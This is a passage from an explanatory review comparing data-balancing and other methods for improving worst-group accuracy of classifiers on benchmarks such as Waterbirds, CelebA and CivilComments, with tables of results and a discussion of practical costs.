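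On CelebA and CivilComments, which have the most unequal classes, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training with both methods that keep all the data, and ended up no better than with no balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the networks overfitted the smallest group in the smaller class. In CelebA this group is blond men, and balancing the classes gives each of their 1,387 images almost six times the weight of an image of a person who isn't blond. Stopping training at the right time seems to prevent the collapse, but choosing that time may require group labels.

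Class undersampling improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA but lowered it on Waterbirds. The group counts suggest why.

| Small group | Original number and share | After class undersampling |
|---|---|---|
| Blond men (CelebA) | 1,387 (0.9%) | 1,387 (2.9%) |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 (1.2%) | 56 (2.5%) |
| Landbirds on water | 184 (3.8%) | About 56 (2.5%) |

Undersampling keeps all the blond men, because they belong to the smaller class, and triples their share of the training data. It discards more than two thirds of the landbirds on water, which belong to the larger class.

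Idrissi and colleagues advised against class undersampling, partly because it might remove most of the worst group by chance. That could explain a poor result on Waterbirds, but probably not their worst result, which was on CivilComments. Class undersampling reached 51.2% there, compared with 61.3% for standard training, even though it keeps about 61,000 comments, with more than 11,000 in each of the four groups. The cause of this poor result remains unclear.

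LaBonte and colleagues propose a mixed method that discards part of the larger class and corrects the remaining imbalance by sampling the smaller class more often. On Waterbirds, the best version kept two landbirds for each waterbird. That leaves about 111 landbirds on water, compared with 56 when undersampling alone balances the classes. The network trains on each waterbird twice as often as each landbird, compared with 3.3 times as often when all the data is kept.

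This version reached 81.1% worst-group accuracy. On CivilComments, a ratio of three to one reached 77.6%. Both results beat all three simpler methods, but class undersampling remained the best on CelebA, at 74.1%. Choosing the method and ratio by accuracy on the worst class, which needs no group labels, led to the same choice on all three datasets.

With a suitable balancing method, worst-group accuracy generally rose with model size, up to 101 million parameters, but it stayed level or fell when the method was unsuitable or the data weren't balanced. Sagawa and colleagues had found that their larger models did worse on their weakest groups, but that pattern doesn't hold for all fine-tuned networks.

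### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Simple balancing also did well in a recent test of text classifiers. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, studied what happens when the link between a document's source and its label changes, a problem much like the one Compton and colleagues found in merged hospital data. In training, the positive label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and the out-of-distribution test reversed this pattern.

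They compared 18 methods on three tasks: detecting drug abuse in clinical notes (SHAC), predicting deaths using hospital records (MIMIC-Location) and recognising hate speech. For each method, they tried 16 combinations of settings, chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, and ran it five times. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the reversed test for some of the methods.

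| Method | SHAC | MIMIC-Location | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| Undersampling | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |
| Oversampling | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| Last-layer retraining | 85% | 35% | 58% | 60% |
| Just Train Twice | 87% | 38% | 49% | 58% |
| Group-DRO | 84% | 36% | 50% | 57% |

Undersampling had the highest average of all 18 methods, with oversampling just behind. The two differed only on hate speech, by 3 points, which is less than either standard deviation (5 and 4 points). This is weak evidence for Tan and colleagues' suggestion that discarding data can be more effective than repeating it. The evidence is stronger that both methods beat standard training, and Tan and colleagues report similar results on three more datasets, with groups defined by sex, race or genre.

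The imbalance in this test was mild. Half the training data came from each source and half had each label, and the four groups made up about 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% of it. Undersampling kept about 40% of the examples, compared with 3.4% on CelebA. The test therefore doesn't show how these methods compare when the smallest group is tiny. Even the best methods misclassified more than half of their worst group in MIMIC-Location, so balancing was far from a complete solution.

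In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) keep all the data and instead change what the classifier has to learn. They train a model of what the inputs in each class look like, then assign a new input to the class that makes it most probable. An ordinary classifier can lower its training loss by using the background alone, but a generative classifier has to model the bird too.

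Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch and used no group labels, even for tuning. The table gives worst-group accuracy, except for Camelyon, where it gives accuracy on tissue images from a new hospital.

| Dataset | Standard training | Just Train Twice | Class balancing | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 31.6% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 42.1% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
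| Camelyon | 78.3% | 65.8% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| fMoW | 27.5% | 31.8% | 26.1% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 53.3% | 55.6% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best on all five datasets, though it beat class balancing only slightly on CelebA. Its different network design may account for part of this advantage. On CivilComments, its average accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for standard training. Li and colleagues did not test undersampling to equal groups, which would have required group labels. Their results therefore show that a method can gain a lot from the full dataset when group labels are missing, but not that it would beat undersampling when those labels are available.

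### The practical costs

Undersampling to equal groups requires a group label for every training example. Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels also matter greatly for tuning when they chose settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. In a separate test, they allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping. The table gives averages over their four datasets.

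| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Change when tuned without group labels | Change with weak regularisation | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.5% | −15.6 | −9.4 | 39 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | −19.7 | −9.9 | 74 |
| Importance weighting | 78.4% | −17.2 | −12.0 | 33 |
| Group-DRO | 80.5% | −14.9 | −10.3 | 39 |
| Undersampling | 78.8% | −10.4 | −1.5 | 5 |

Every method lost more than 10 points without group labels for tuning, more than the difference between the best and worst methods in the table. This may explain why standard training scored 79.7% on CelebA in Idrissi and colleagues' tests but only 46.9% in those of Kirichenko and colleagues, who did not use group labels to tune it. Someone with a limited budget for group labels might do well to label a validation set first.

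The table also shows that undersampling is much faster, and that it depends little on regularisation, as the theory of maximum-margin classifiers would suggest. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying it first for these reasons.

When the minority group is tiny, the result depends heavily on which examples are in it. A different sample of 56 waterbirds on land might produce a noticeably different classifier. Repeated runs understate this uncertainty because they all keep the same 56 images and change only the majority images. Averaging several undersampled fits has the same limitation.

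Average accuracy may also fall. On CelebA, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy by 41 points but lowered average accuracy by 4. If the worst group was blond men, who make up less than 1% of the data, their gain added less than 0.4 points to the average, so accuracy on the other groups combined must have fallen by more than 4 points. Whether this is acceptable depends on how common each group will be when the classifier is used and how serious errors on that group are.

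Undersampling to equal group sizes becomes impractical when the misleading feature has many values. Tan and colleagues give the example of clinical data with hundreds of rare conditions, where the rarest one limits how much data undersampling can keep. With 100 conditions, two labels and only five records in the smallest group, undersampling would leave 1,000 records, even if the hospital had millions.
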